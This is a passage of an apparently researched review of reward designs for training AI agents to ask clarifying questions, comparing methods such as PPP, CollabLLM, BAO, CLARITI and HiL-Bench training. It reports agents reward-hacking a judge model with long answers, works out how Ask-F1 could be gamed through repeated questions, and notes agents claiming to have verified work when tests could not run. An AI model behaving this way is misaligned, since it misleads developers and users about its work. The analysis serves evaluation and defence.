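PPP averages 62.04 across the six columns, 16.7 points above the untrained model and 21.6 above GPT-5. PPP and GPT-5 were almost level at finding the right functions. Nearly three-fifths of PPP's lead over GPT-5 comes from one column, the preference score on code, and without it the average lead would be 10.7 points. Unlike PPP, GPT-5 had no training in UserVille and its particular preferences.

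Sun and colleagues also average the preference score only over sessions in which the agent asked something. The agent asked in about 50% of vague code sessions before training and in 100% after PPP training, so the two scores cover different sets of sessions. When a user wants no questions, a session in which the agent respects this preference is left out of the average, while one in which it asks anyway scores 0. Good behaviour towards this user can therefore never raise the score. If the 100% figure covers all the preferences, the PPP agent asked this user questions too.

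The metrics are also close to the rewards. The same simulator grades effort in training and in the main test, with the same three categories, although Sun and colleagues point out that their effort score is a separate yes-or-no measure that doesn't depend on the coefficients. An agent that had learned which questions GPT-5-Nano grades as easy would still score well, whether or not people found them easy.

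### Fewer questions, and better ones

The clearest evidence about over-asking comes from a preliminary test of the effort coefficients:

| Effort reward | Questions per session | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

Without the effort reward, the agent asked many questions, as expected when asking carried no penalty, and about half of them were poor. Penalties cut the number of questions by more than four-fifths, and the bonus then restored some of the good ones. The bonus therefore had some effect despite clipping, presumably on attempts that fell short of full marks.

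The penalties also cost the agent good questions, which went from 2.39 per session to 0.72. The test doesn't show whether the user would have missed them. In the main experiment, the agents with and without the added rewards completed tasks about equally well, so the lost questions may have contributed little. (The comparison is rough, since the coefficient test was a separate, preliminary one.)

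These results partly explain why agents ask too few questions. Given vague tasks and a user who replies, the agent learned to ask without any reward for asking. A shortage of such tasks in ordinary training could therefore account for much of the failure to ask seen on benchmarks like HiL-Bench. Rewarding task success alone causes a different problem, because it gives the agent no reason to keep its questions few, easy to answer or in the form the user wants.

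During PPP training, the average number of questions per session rose from about 0.5 to 1.2. Low-effort questions became steadily more common, medium-effort questions increased and then declined, and high-effort questions stayed rare. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent first learned to ask more questions and then to ask better ones. When they removed the effort reward, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing, and they describe that agent as lazy because it relied on the user for information.

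The PPP agent also learned when a question was unnecessary. On search, it asked in 85% of the sessions with vague requests, up from 51% before training, but on both kinds of task it seldom asked when the request was precise. A rule that forces an agent to ask at least one question, like the one Li and colleagues tried with GPT-6 Astra, makes it ask even when the request is precise. The vague requests in UserVille may be unusually easy to recognise, though. An 11-word bug report obviously lacks detail, whereas most of the gaps in HiL-Bench appear only after the agent has started work.

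Before training, when the agent couldn't ask questions, its F1 score on code localisation was 64.50 with precise requests and 44.11 with vague ones. Letting it ask about the vague requests brought no improvement, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a poor interaction strategy.

### How preferences fade without a reward

Sun and colleagues also tracked the eight held-out preferences during training. With all three rewards, the agent got better at following every one of them, although it was never rewarded for doing so. With only the task and effort rewards, some scores rose at first, but after about 100 of the 200 training steps the agent started to disregard the preferences. When the user had asked for questions in JSON, the share written that way fell from 1.00 to 0.30.

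In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such declines are caused by competition for resources. That is an unlikely explanation here, because wrapping a question in JSON takes very little effort. Every training request came with a preference that had no weight in this version's reward, so the agent may have learned that such instructions don't matter. The effort reward may also have favoured plainly worded questions, which would explain why the preference score on code was lower with that reward than without it. The experiment can't separate these two possibilities.

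A few preferences affect task success even when the agent isn't rewarded for following them. The user who only picks from options replies "I don't know" to any other question, and so does the amateur user when a question is too technical. An agent that ignores these two preferences loses information it needs, so an outcome reward gives it some reason to follow them. It loses no such information by ignoring a preference for JSON or for short questions, so these are the preferences it is most likely to ignore when only success is rewarded.

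### From finding functions to repairing code

Code localisation is only the first part of a repair, so Sun and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to complete repairs. They gave the PPP agent 100 tasks from SWE-bench, where it had to edit the code and pass the project's tests. On vague requests, its success rate rose during training from 29% to about 36%. The number of questions per task rose from about 0.1 to 1.8, and an even larger share of them were low effort than in localisation.

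One of these repairs involved a bug in software for handling time series. According to the vague request, removing a column produced a confusing error message, that the program expected a column called "time" but found "time". The agent tried for 14 turns to reproduce the error and failed, then asked which sequence of operations had caused it. The simulated user replied that the error came from overriding an internal list of required columns and then deleting one of them. The agent then wrote a correct fix.

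A user would want this kind of question, because the agent had tried on its own first and was missing a fact it needed. The reply is less realistic because it names the exact internal setting involved, which the simulator could take from the original issue. Someone who had sent in a vague one-line complaint might not have known about the setting.

On precise requests, the success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53.0%. With only 100 tasks, neither this drop nor the seven-point gain on vague requests is much larger than chance could produce. If both are real, the training made the agent better at handling missing information but slightly worse at repairing code when it had all the information from the start.

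### Other simulators

Sun and colleagues retested the PPP agent on code localisation with four other OpenAI models as the simulated user. The task score stayed between 54.66 and 58.06, so the agent evidently hadn't learned to depend on GPT-5-Nano's answers specifically. They regard the variation as small, but the other two scores varied more. The effort score ranged from 74.85 with GPT-4o to 89.45 with GPT-5, and the preference score from 83.25 to 95.88. The simulated user both answers the agent's questions and grades the agent, so it is hard to know whether the conversations changed or only the grading.

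All five simulators are also general-purpose models playing a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters. They trained copies of a small chat assistant with GRPO, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on what real people had written to chatbots.

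The assistant that practised with the role-playing model earned more reward in training. But when 283 people compared assistants, they preferred it to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (plus or minus 4.2 points), which is no better than chance. The assistant that practised with the more human-like simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. It also performed well when Suh and colleagues paired it with role-playing simulators it hadn't trained with, whereas the assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the human-like one. So the PPP agent's good results with four more role-playing simulators don't establish how well it would do with people.

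Giving the role-playing model a personality, such as impatience, is fairly close to what UserVille does with preferences. In an automated test on real requests, Suh and colleagues found that this helped, but less than using the human-like simulator. Assistants trained with the plain role-player had a 55% win rate against the untrained assistant, compared with 61% when the role-player had personalities and 68% with the human-like simulator. Replacing the role-player with a larger model hardly helped.

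Their assistants were much smaller than Seed-OSS-36B and held ordinary conversations instead of using tools, so the numbers may not carry over. They also found that the differences between the two simulators were largest in open-ended work such as creative writing, and not significant on mathematics and coding requests. They suggest this is because success on mathematics and coding depends mainly on problem-solving. By that reasoning, the PPP agent's task scores are probably more reliable than its effort and preference scores, which measure only how it deals with the user.

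*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks from tau-bench. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and many of them rated the agent more favourably than people did. If GPT-5-Nano behaves the same way, UserVille may overstate how useful users' answers are and understate how much the agent's questions annoy them.

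An agent's measured success can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), it varied by up to nine percentage points on tau-bench retail tasks. Agents did worse with simulated users than with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. UserVille's preferences include one for Italian, but none represents how different people phrase requests or answer questions.

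### A test with real users

In a follow-up study, 33 participants worked on software issues with the PPP agent, the untrained Seed-OSS model and GPT-5, without knowing which one they were using. They could answer the agent's questions, reply to its follow-ups and check its current patch. The results on effort were mixed, and the PPP agent resolved a smaller share of the issues than GPT-5.

On the simulated tests, the PPP agent matched GPT-5 at finding the functions to change. But it had trained only on finding them, not on writing repairs, which may be why it fell behind when people needed working code. Participants said it often found the right functions quickly from a vague report, but sometimes made changes that were wrong or larger than necessary.

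Their comments on the conversations are more favourable to the training and show that it carried over to people to some degree. They said the untrained model asked questions inconsistently and frequently ignored their stated preferences. The PPP agent often asked clarifying questions and in many cases followed strict rules, such as offering only options to choose from or using exactly two sentences.

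The improvement carried over to real users less completely than the PPP agent's simulated preference score of 89% would suggest. Participants complained that its questions could be too general, too numerous, repeated or in the wrong format. They also found that GPT-5, which had a simulated preference score of 13% on code, asked relevant questions in many cases and could respect strict preferences when it took them into account. For these two agents, at least, the simulated scores greatly exaggerated the difference that people found.

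Participants also complained about two other behaviours that the three rewards barely addressed. When a participant couldn't supply a detail, the PPP agent sometimes kept repeating itself instead of carrying on without it. The effort reward penalises unanswerable questions, but it doesn't teach the agent what to do after asking one. The agent also sometimes claimed to have verified its work when the tests could not run. Participants made a similar complaint about the untrained model, so PPP training probably didn't cause this behaviour, but none of its rewards discouraged it.

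## In what other ways have interaction objectives been built into training?

PPP graded whole sessions, with fixed bonuses and deductions for the kinds of questions an agent asked. Other teams tied the reward to the rest of the conversation, to how often the agent turns to the user, to the content of its questions, or to a list of facts it should ask about. Some of these rewards don't include task success.

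### Judging a reply by the conversation that follows

When a reward covers a whole session, a good question gets a low score if the agent later makes an unrelated mistake. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by scoring each reply separately, based on what tends to happen after it. It trains chat assistants that hold ordinary conversations.

They argue that the usual training on human ratings rewards replies one at a time, which favours a finished-looking draft over a question. Their *multiturn-aware reward* for a reply $m_j$ is the expected score of the whole conversation, given the conversation so far ($t_j^h$) and the user's goal ($g$):

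$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid t_j^h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t_j^f}\left[R^*(t_j^h \cup \{m_j\} \cup t_j^f \mid g)\right].$$

Here $t_j^f$ is one way the conversation could continue. To estimate the average, a user simulator that knows the goal continues the conversation several times from the same reply. A window $w$ limits how many further turns each continuation can have, because simulating them is expensive. The score of a conversation is roughly

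$$R^* \approx S(\text{final solution}, y_g) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}.$$

The first term compares the final solution with a reference solution $y_g$. The second penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. The third is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement.

In the export bug example, asking about missing addresses raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. If the reward counts only the immediate result, a guess is worth 0.4 and a question is worth 0, since the question contains no code. If the reward also counts the next exchange, the question is worth 0.9 and the value of the guess depends on the simulated user. If the user never checks the work, the guess is still worth 0.4. If the user always spots a wrong repair and the second attempt succeeds 90% of the time, the guess is worth $0.4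 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.94$, slightly more than the question. The penalty for text can then make the question the better choice again, because the user has to read a wrong repair first. So a simulator that corrects every mistake can make guessing look better than it would be with a busy person.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses at the details and gives code that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words. The other asks what the user wants. After the guess, the simulated user corrects the assumptions, but the final code is still wrong. A judge that rates only immediate helpfulness scores the guess higher, while the multiturn-aware reward is much higher for the question when it accounts for the next two or three turns.

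Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. The table shows results for the method that did best overall of the several they used, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Document scores measure similarity to a reference article, and token counts are in thousands per conversation.

| Assistant | Documents: score | Documents: tokens | Code: pass rate | Code: tokens | Maths: accuracy | Maths: tokens |
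|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 2.49 | 9.3% | 1.59 | 11.0% | 3.40 |
| Untrained, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 2.18 | 11.0% | 1.51 | 12.5% | 2.90 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 2.00 | 13.0% | 1.31 | 16.5% | 2.37 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative and averaged over the three tasks. The absolute gains over the prompted model are 1.8 to 4 points. The conversations were also shorter, so the extra questions seem to have saved more text than they added.

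The training also carried over to a test of ambiguous and clear questions about short passages. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. So it became better at telling the two apart, but it also asked many more unnecessary questions.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model. They spent 15.6% less time than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Some participants complained that CollabLLM asked them to repeat information they had already given.

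This result with people is better than the one Suh and colleagues found for an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator, although CollabLLM was also trained with one. The two studies used different rewards and compared assistants differently, so it is hard to say why. It may have helped that the participants were writing documents, a task close to one in CollabLLM's training.

### Charging for contact with the user

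A more direct way to protect the user's time is to penalize the agent each time it turns to the user. The main experiment on this uses practice environments from *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced eight. In most of them, a simulated user has information the agent needs, such as travel preferences. At each turn, the agent chooses one of up to three operations. *Action* sends a message to the simulated user, *Search* looks something up, and *Answer* submits a solution for checking.

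The environments reward progress at the turn where it happens, so Qian and colleagues could compare ways of adding up these rewards. One is a plain sum. Another discounts later turns:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-1} r_j.$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, a solution on the third turn is worth 0.64 and one on the tenth turn 0.13. This already discourages taking up the user's time, although a search reduces the reward as much as a question does. Qian and colleagues found that the choice of total reward mattered more than how they divided credit among the turns.

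They also report that their trained models could do better with real users than with simulated ones, because the real users offered helpful guidance. In the tau-bench comparison in the previous section, however, the simulated users were more cooperative. The difference between real and simulated users probably depends on the task and on the simulator's instructions.

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, tried the simple charge first. They subtracted a weighted count of user contacts from the task reward:

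$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) - w\,U(\tau)\right],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the task reward for a session $\tau$ and $U(\tau)$ is the number of contacts. They tried three values of the weight $w$. Charging for contact reduced the user's effort, but it also reduced success.

They attribute this to sparse rewards, which give the agent too little guidance about how to gather information. A simple calculation also supports this explanation. In these experiments, a contact means submitting an answer for checking. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, a right answer earns 1, and each contact carries a penalty of $w$, the expected reward for submitting is $p - w$. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters solved about 5% of the problems in one of the environments. With a penalty of 0.1, such a model would lose reward on average whenever it submitted an answer, so training could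 teach it not to submit answers before it had learned to find correct ones.

Yao and colleagues therefore dropped the charge and trained the agent in two stages, a method they call BAO. First, the agent imitates example sessions in which GPT-4o shows four habits:

- keeping track of what it has learned so far
- revising a hypothesis when new evidence contradicts it
- gathering information early and leaving answers for later
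- asking specific questions instead of vague or repeated ones

Then it trains with GRPO and two penalties. One subtracts a small amount whenever the agent contacts the user twice without gathering information in between. The other applies when the agent fails after using only $T'$ of its $T$ turns, for instance because it used up its text limit on reasoning. This penalty subtracts $\lambda(T - T')/T'$ from every turn, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early.

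In the main Function-Gym experiment, a correct answer earned 1 and the penalty for consecutive contacts was only 0.002. As with PPP's small bonus, the size of such a penalty can matter little in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. This may be why raising the penalty tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005, reduced submissions only from 24% to 21% of actions.

### What BAO counts as contact

Yao and colleagues used three of the UserRL environments. In Function-Gym, the agent works out a hidden formula by trying inputs and seeing the outputs. In Telepathy-Gym, it asks yes-or-no questions to identify what the simulated user is thinking of. In Turtle-Gym, it asks questions to uncover the hidden explanation of a strange story.

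In all three, only a submitted answer counts as contact with the user. Questions count as contact with the environment, even though Qian and colleagues describe the same operation as direct communication with the simulated user. An agent in Telepathy-Gym that asks ten questions and submits one answer has contacted the user once in eleven actions. For the export bug, handing over a repair and asking whether it is right would count as contact with the user, but asking what to put in the address cell would not.

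The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter model. UserRL refers to the best of Qian and colleagues' training configurations, and the last column shows the percentage of all actions that were submissions.

| Environment | Training | Right first time | Right within two tries | Final score | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-Gym | UserRL | 24.4 | 41.0 | 52.6 | 37.6 |
| | BAO | 26.9 | 53.5 | 69.2 | 21.5 |
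| | BAO without penalties | 33.3 | 46.2 | 71.8 | 37.6 |
| Telepathy-Gym | UserRL | 48.8 | 51.2 | 65.9 | 42.5 |
| | BAO | 51.2 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| | BAO without penalties | 39.0 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 52.9 |
| Turtle-Gym | UserRL | 4.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 76.2 |
| | BAO | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| | BAO without penalties | 7.3 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 87.0 |

BAO did at least as well as UserRL on every measure of success, with far fewer submissions. But the test sets are small, and BAO's lead on first answers is two problems out of 78 in Function-Gym and one out of 41 in Telepathy-Gym. The gains are larger later in the session, when the agent has to recover from a wrong answer. In Function-Gym, BAO eventually solved 54 problems and UserRL solved 41. In one session that Yao and colleagues describe, the UserRL agent tried a few inputs, submitted a wrong answer, and then kept guessing until it ran out of turns.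 On the same problem, the BAO agent reviewed its evidence and tested new inputs before answering again.

The penalties account for most of the drop in submissions. Without them, the agent submitted answers at least about as often as the UserRL agent. It also got slightly more answers right in Function-Gym without them, so there may still be a small trade-off between success and contact. But the penalties weren't enough on their own. When Yao and colleagues kept them but didn't teach the four habits first, the final score in Function-Gym fell to 47.4%, below UserRL's.

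The BAO paper describes its agents as comparable or even superior to commercial models. That holds against GPT-4o in Function-Gym, where GPT-4o scored 14.1%. But GPT-5 outscored the 4-billion-parameter BAO agent in all three environments, and its score in Turtle-Gym was about three times as high.

The experiment provides decent evidence that an agent can learn to do more of its own checking before it gives someone an answer. It provides little evidence about clarifying questions, because an agent that asked twice as many would be rated less demanding by this measure.

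### Rewarding the content of the questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) also wanted to save the user effort, but they rewarded the content of the questions. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to read a software issue and write all its questions before a separate agent starts work. That agent is Seed-OSS-36B without further training, the same model that Sun and colleagues used as the starting point for PPP.

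They first studied which kinds of missing information lower the agent's success rate most. They drew up six categories of information, such as error information, expected behaviour and software versions, from experts' notes on 112 vague issues. They then had GPT-5 rewrite SWE-bench issues with some of the categories removed. The agent's success rate was 23.7% across 700 of these rewrites, compared with 43.8% on the full versions.

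Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a model to predict success from the categories of information present in an issue, then used Shapley values to measure how far each category moved the prediction. Shapley values divide credit for a result by averaging how much each contributor changes it when added to different combinations of the others. Error information had the largest effect, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour was lower, at 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers treat the order as a trend, not a significant ranking.

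They also claim that the information people most often leave out is not what the agent most needs, but their figures conflict. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the vague issues and error information from 33%, while their table reverses the two numbers. If the table is right, the information the agent most needs is also what people most often leave out.

The reward for a set of questions has four parts, each a number between 0 and 1:

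1. *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. *Diversity* is the share that don't resemble one another or the questions the model asks about other issues.
3. *Answerability* is the share whose answers appear in the full version of the issue.
4. *Task relevance* is the average importance of the categories the questions belong to, based on the Shapley values.

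The final reward is the unweighted average of the four, but a judge model checks them in order, and a set of questions that fails one stage gets zero. The order matters because a question that merely repeats the issue can always be answered from the full version. If answerability came first, the model could score well by asking for information it already had. Stock questions such as "which version are you using?" pose a similar problem because they are often answerable but ignore the particular issue.

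The reward doesn't include task success, because running the agent on every set of questions would take too much compute. It uses Shapley values as a proxy, but these are averages over many issues. In the export bug, the user's missing requirement is the blank cell, which falls under expected behaviour. A question about the error message falls under the highest-weighted category, which has more than three times the weight of expected behaviour, so the relevance reward would favour that question even though it matters less here.

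### Did CLARITI's questions help?

On 250 vague issues, CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions:

| Source of questions | Issues resolved | Answerability | Relevance | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 0.339 | 0.576 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 0.580 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 0.373 | 0.622 | 3.0 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 0.382 | 0.583 | 1.5 |
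| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 0.341 | 0.613 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 0.390 | 0.596 | 2.2 |
| Full issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | – | – | – |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by three issues, so "equal" is a fair description. The reduction in questions is much clearer. CLARITI devoted 26% of its questions to error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. For an issue about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for a screenshot, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked the user, among other things, to distinguish two kinds of space in an intermediate file, which few people who report bugs could do.

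Even so, a user could answer only about 37% of CLARITI's questions, roughly the same rate as for GPT-5's. CLARITI therefore reduces the user's burden mainly by asking fewer questions.

The two scores meant to measure question quality also explain success poorly. Before reinforcement learning, the model's questions were slightly more answerable than GPT-5's and about as relevant, yet the agent resolved 24.2% of issues with them, compared with 35.6% with GPT-5's. The obvious difference is that the model asked 1.5 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1, so the agent learned less in total. Both scores are averages per question, so they don't measure how much the questions cover together.

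Removing the answerability reward lowered success by 12 points, although answerability fell only from 0.373 to 0.341. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions hurt the agent by filling its context with useless text. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-5 Nano asked twice as many questions, which were no more answerable, and they still raised success by 7 points over asking nothing.

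CLARITI asks all its questions before work begins, so it can only ask about gaps that are visible in the issue. It would probably miss most of the gaps in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which agents tend to notice only after they start work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that CLARITI struggles when noticing a gap requires understanding the code.

### Rewarding questions that hit a known gap

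Scale AI had a simpler way to tell whether a question was useful in HiL-Bench, because its annotators had deliberately left every gap in the tasks and recorded the answer. It trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on a reward based on Ask-F1, the benchmark's measure of question quality. Ask-F1 gives one number at the end of a session, which is hard to learn from, so Scale AI split it into two parts for the reward.

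The agent gets +0.3 for each question that targets a planted gap and −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved gap. At the end, it also gets the share of gaps it found. Writing $B$ for the set of gaps, the total is

$$R = \sum_t r_{\text{step}}(q_t) + \frac{|B_{\text{found}}|}{|B|}.$$

Whether the agent completes the task doesn't enter the reward. For a task with four gaps, the reward and Ask-F1 compare as follows:

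| What the agent does | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Asks one question, which finds a gap | 0.55 | 40% |
| Finds all four gaps with four questions | 2.2 | 100% |
| Finds all four gaps with 20 questions | 0.6 | 33% |

Both measures rank the efficient agent first. Ask-F1 ranks the agent that asks 20 questions below the one that asks once, while the training reward ranks it slightly above. The training reward's ranking is arguably more sensible, since an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. In general, a question is worth asking under the training reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. This threshold is the same however busy the user is.

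The team trained separate models for software and database tasks, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks for each. It reports that precision, recall and pass rate all rose on the test tasks, but it plots the results without stating the numbers in the text. Each model also asked better questions on the other kind of task, though these gains were smaller. With 30 test tasks, one extra pass moves the pass rate by more than three points, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

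The rise in the pass rate is encouraging because passing was not part of the reward. Better questions might not raise the pass rate on benchmarks such as PersonaCUABench, where asking and succeeding are less closely linked than in HiL-Bench.

The team interprets the transfer between domains as proof that the trained model learned a general skill, detecting uncertainty it can't resolve on its own. But the model could also have learned to ask narrow questions, which would help in both domains because the same model answers its questions in each, rejecting broad ones and accepting narrow ones.

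Every HiL-Bench task also contains at least three gaps. If the training tasks came from the benchmark, as their number suggests, the model never practised on a task with no gaps, where it should have asked nothing. PPP's training included a precise version of each task to give the model that practice.

### Rewarding questions whose answers change the result

Identifying missing information is useful only if learning it makes a difference. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) builds this into the reward. Its models answer questions about photographs, but the picture alone isn't enough to answer them. For example, whether a driver may use the left lane depends on the country.

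Cao and colleagues use one model, the controller, to decide whether to ask a clarifying question and another to write it. They separate the two because the controller needs training on both ambiguous and clear cases, whereas the question writer needs only ambiguous ones. The question writer gets a reward of 0.5 if the reply changes the final answer and a penalty of 0.3 if it doesn't. It also gets smaller rewards for relevance and for not repeating the original question, and up to 1 more for resembling a question that a person had approved.

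On ClearVQA, a set of questions about images that the models hadn't trained on, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 8.3% correctly without this training and 34.5% with it. It got 20.5% when it always asked for clarification, so choosing when to ask added about 14 points. Perfect decisions about when to ask would have raised accuracy to 41.8%. The controller made the right decision on only 53% of these questions, which is barely better than chance if half of them were ambiguous.

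The 0.5 reward follows the same logic as the assistance game, in which a question has value only if its answer could change what the agent does. But the agent also earns the full 0.5 when a misleading reply turns its right answer into a wrong one. Cao and colleagues guard against this in their evaluation by measuring accuracy separately, though the training reward doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. It also gives nothing when the user confirms what the agent already planned, such as leaving the address cell blank, although the user might have been glad of the chance to object.

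### What the designers had to know

All of these methods need information during training that the agent won't have when people use it:

| Method | What the designer must know | How the reward accounts for the user's effort |
|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM | The user's goal and a reference solution | A charge per token, up to a maximum |
| BAO | How to check an answer | A penalty for consecutive submissions |
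| CLARITI | The full issue, and the average importance of each kind of information | A lower score for redundant or unanswerable questions |
| HiL-Bench training | Every gap and its answer | 0.1 for each wasted question |
| Clarify or Answer | Which cases are ambiguous, and a good question for each | A penalty if the reply changes nothing |

CLARITI and the HiL-Bench training both use tasks that were complete until someone removed part of them, which is the easiest way to know the hidden answer. This method doesn't cover requirements that the user hasn't thought of yet. CollabLLM comes closest to covering them, because its simulated user reacts to drafts as well as to questions, but that user still has a fixed goal from the start.

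The penalties for burdening the user are mostly based on guesses. Wu and colleagues measured how long people spent with their assistant, but only after training. During training, the penalty per token is the same for every user, as is the penalty for a wasted question in HiL-Bench. PPP varied its penalties with each user's preferences, but its designers also chose the size of those penalties.

None of these rewards includes the loss from wrong work, $L$ in the earlier inequality, so an agent trained on them has no incentive to ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. Teaching it to do so would require training tasks in which some mistakes do more damage than others, and someone would have to specify how much more.

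## How can rewards for good interaction be gamed?

Every reward in the previous section is a proxy for something a user would want, such as fewer interruptions or better questions. A judge model, a simulated user or a formula measures how much of it the agent has provided. An agent can therefore raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in whichever of these is used, just as a coding agent can exploit a weak test.

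### Long answers that confuse the judge

Yao and colleagues saw this happen with the story puzzles in Turtle-Gym. In one puzzle, the hidden explanation depends on programmers' slang, in which a "pile of excrement" means old code that is hard to maintain. When the agent submits an explanation, a judge model compares it with a list of the story's main components. Each component earns credit only once, so the agent gains nothing by resubmitting a correct point.

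That rule blocks one exploit, but agents found another. They repeatedly submitted long answers that confused the judge, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that also played the user. The judge then leaked part of the hidden explanation or gave credit for components the answer didn't clearly cover.

For testing, Yao and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o in both roles, then divided each agent's test reward by its training reward. A ratio close to 1 means the agent kept its reward when the judge changed, and a low ratio means it lost most of it. The table compares the two 4-billion-parameter agents, one trained with UserRL and one with BAO. The training rewards are calculated from the other two columns, assuming that the ratios use the test scores in the paper's main results.

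| Agent | Reward in testing | Ratio | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 0.059 | 0.154 | about 0.39 |
| BAO | 0.113 | 0.575 | about 0.20 |

The UserRL agent earned about twice as much as the BAO agent in training and about half as much in testing. A developer who looked only at training rewards would have picked the worse agent. The UserRL agent also wrote much longer answers, as one would expect if it was exploiting the judge. (The paper's text describes both ratios as high, but 0.154 means that about 85% of the reward disappeared.)

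The ratio reflects more than gaming. GPT-4o may grade more strictly or answer questions differently, and the test puzzles are new, so an honest agent would probably lose some reward too. Both agents faced the same changes, so the difference between their ratios is better evidence of gaming than either ratio alone. The BAO agent still lost more than 40% of its reward, so some of that reward may also have come from exploiting the judge.

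Yao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the habits that BAO teaches and to its penalties. The penalty for submitting twice in a row should discourage repeated long answers. Without the penalties, the BAO agent scored 0.081 in testing, between the scores of the two agents in the table, so the penalties probably account for part of the improvement.

Removing the judge model is a more reliable defence where the task allows it. Function-Gym checks answers with fixed rules, so there is no judge to exploit. But fixed rules can't grade a freely worded explanation, or most of what makes a question considerate. There, a developer can at least test the agent with a judge that wasn't used in training, and watch for answers that get longer as the training reward rises.

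### Can an agent game Ask-F1?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* states that the structure of Ask-F1 prevents agents from gaming it by spamming questions. The metric penalizes irrelevant questions, but its published definition doesn't penalize repeated ones. A question counts as relevant if it concerns any planted gap, even one the agent has already resolved, so an agent can raise its precision by repeating a relevant question.

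Here is the effect on a task with five gaps:

| Questions asked | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 good | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 good, 10 irrelevant | 33% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 5 good, 10 irrelevant, 15 repeats of good ones | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |

Between the second row and the third, the agent doubles the number of questions the user has to answer, and its score rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Repeating good questions also works in the benchmark's own example, where an agent asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps. If that agent adds a total of 88 repeats of its good questions, its Ask-F1 rises from 14.5% to about 73%. Repeats can't raise recall, so the agent still has to find the gaps. But the metric includes precision to penalize agents that find gaps by spamming the user, and the repeats cancel that penalty.

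These figures are calculated from the definition, not measured in agents. The benchmark's software may handle repeated questions differently, and the four models in its main test averaged at most 6.6 questions per task. The flaw matters more if developers train agents to maximise Ask-F1, which the Scale AI team presents as a training target. Counting each gap only once when calculating precision would be a simple fix. The agent in the third row would then have a precision of 5 out of 30 and an Ask-F1 of 0.29.

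The reward the team used in training closes this loophole by subtracting 0.1 for each question about a gap the agent has already resolved. Under that reward, the agent in the second row earns 1.5 but loses all of it for its 15 repeated questions, leaving a total of 0.

The training reward still depends on a judge model, which decides whether each question targets a gap. When the team compared its decisions with human labels, about 97% of the questions it accepted did target a gap, and it accepted 91% of all the questions that did. These are good results for ordinary questions, but training can lead the agent to unusual wordings that this judge wrongly accepts. Wrongly accepted questions only slightly inflate benchmark scores, so the team regards them as a minor problem. They are more serious in training, where each one earns 0.3 the first time it is counted as hitting a gap and also gives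 the agent the exact answer.

### Redundant and generic questions

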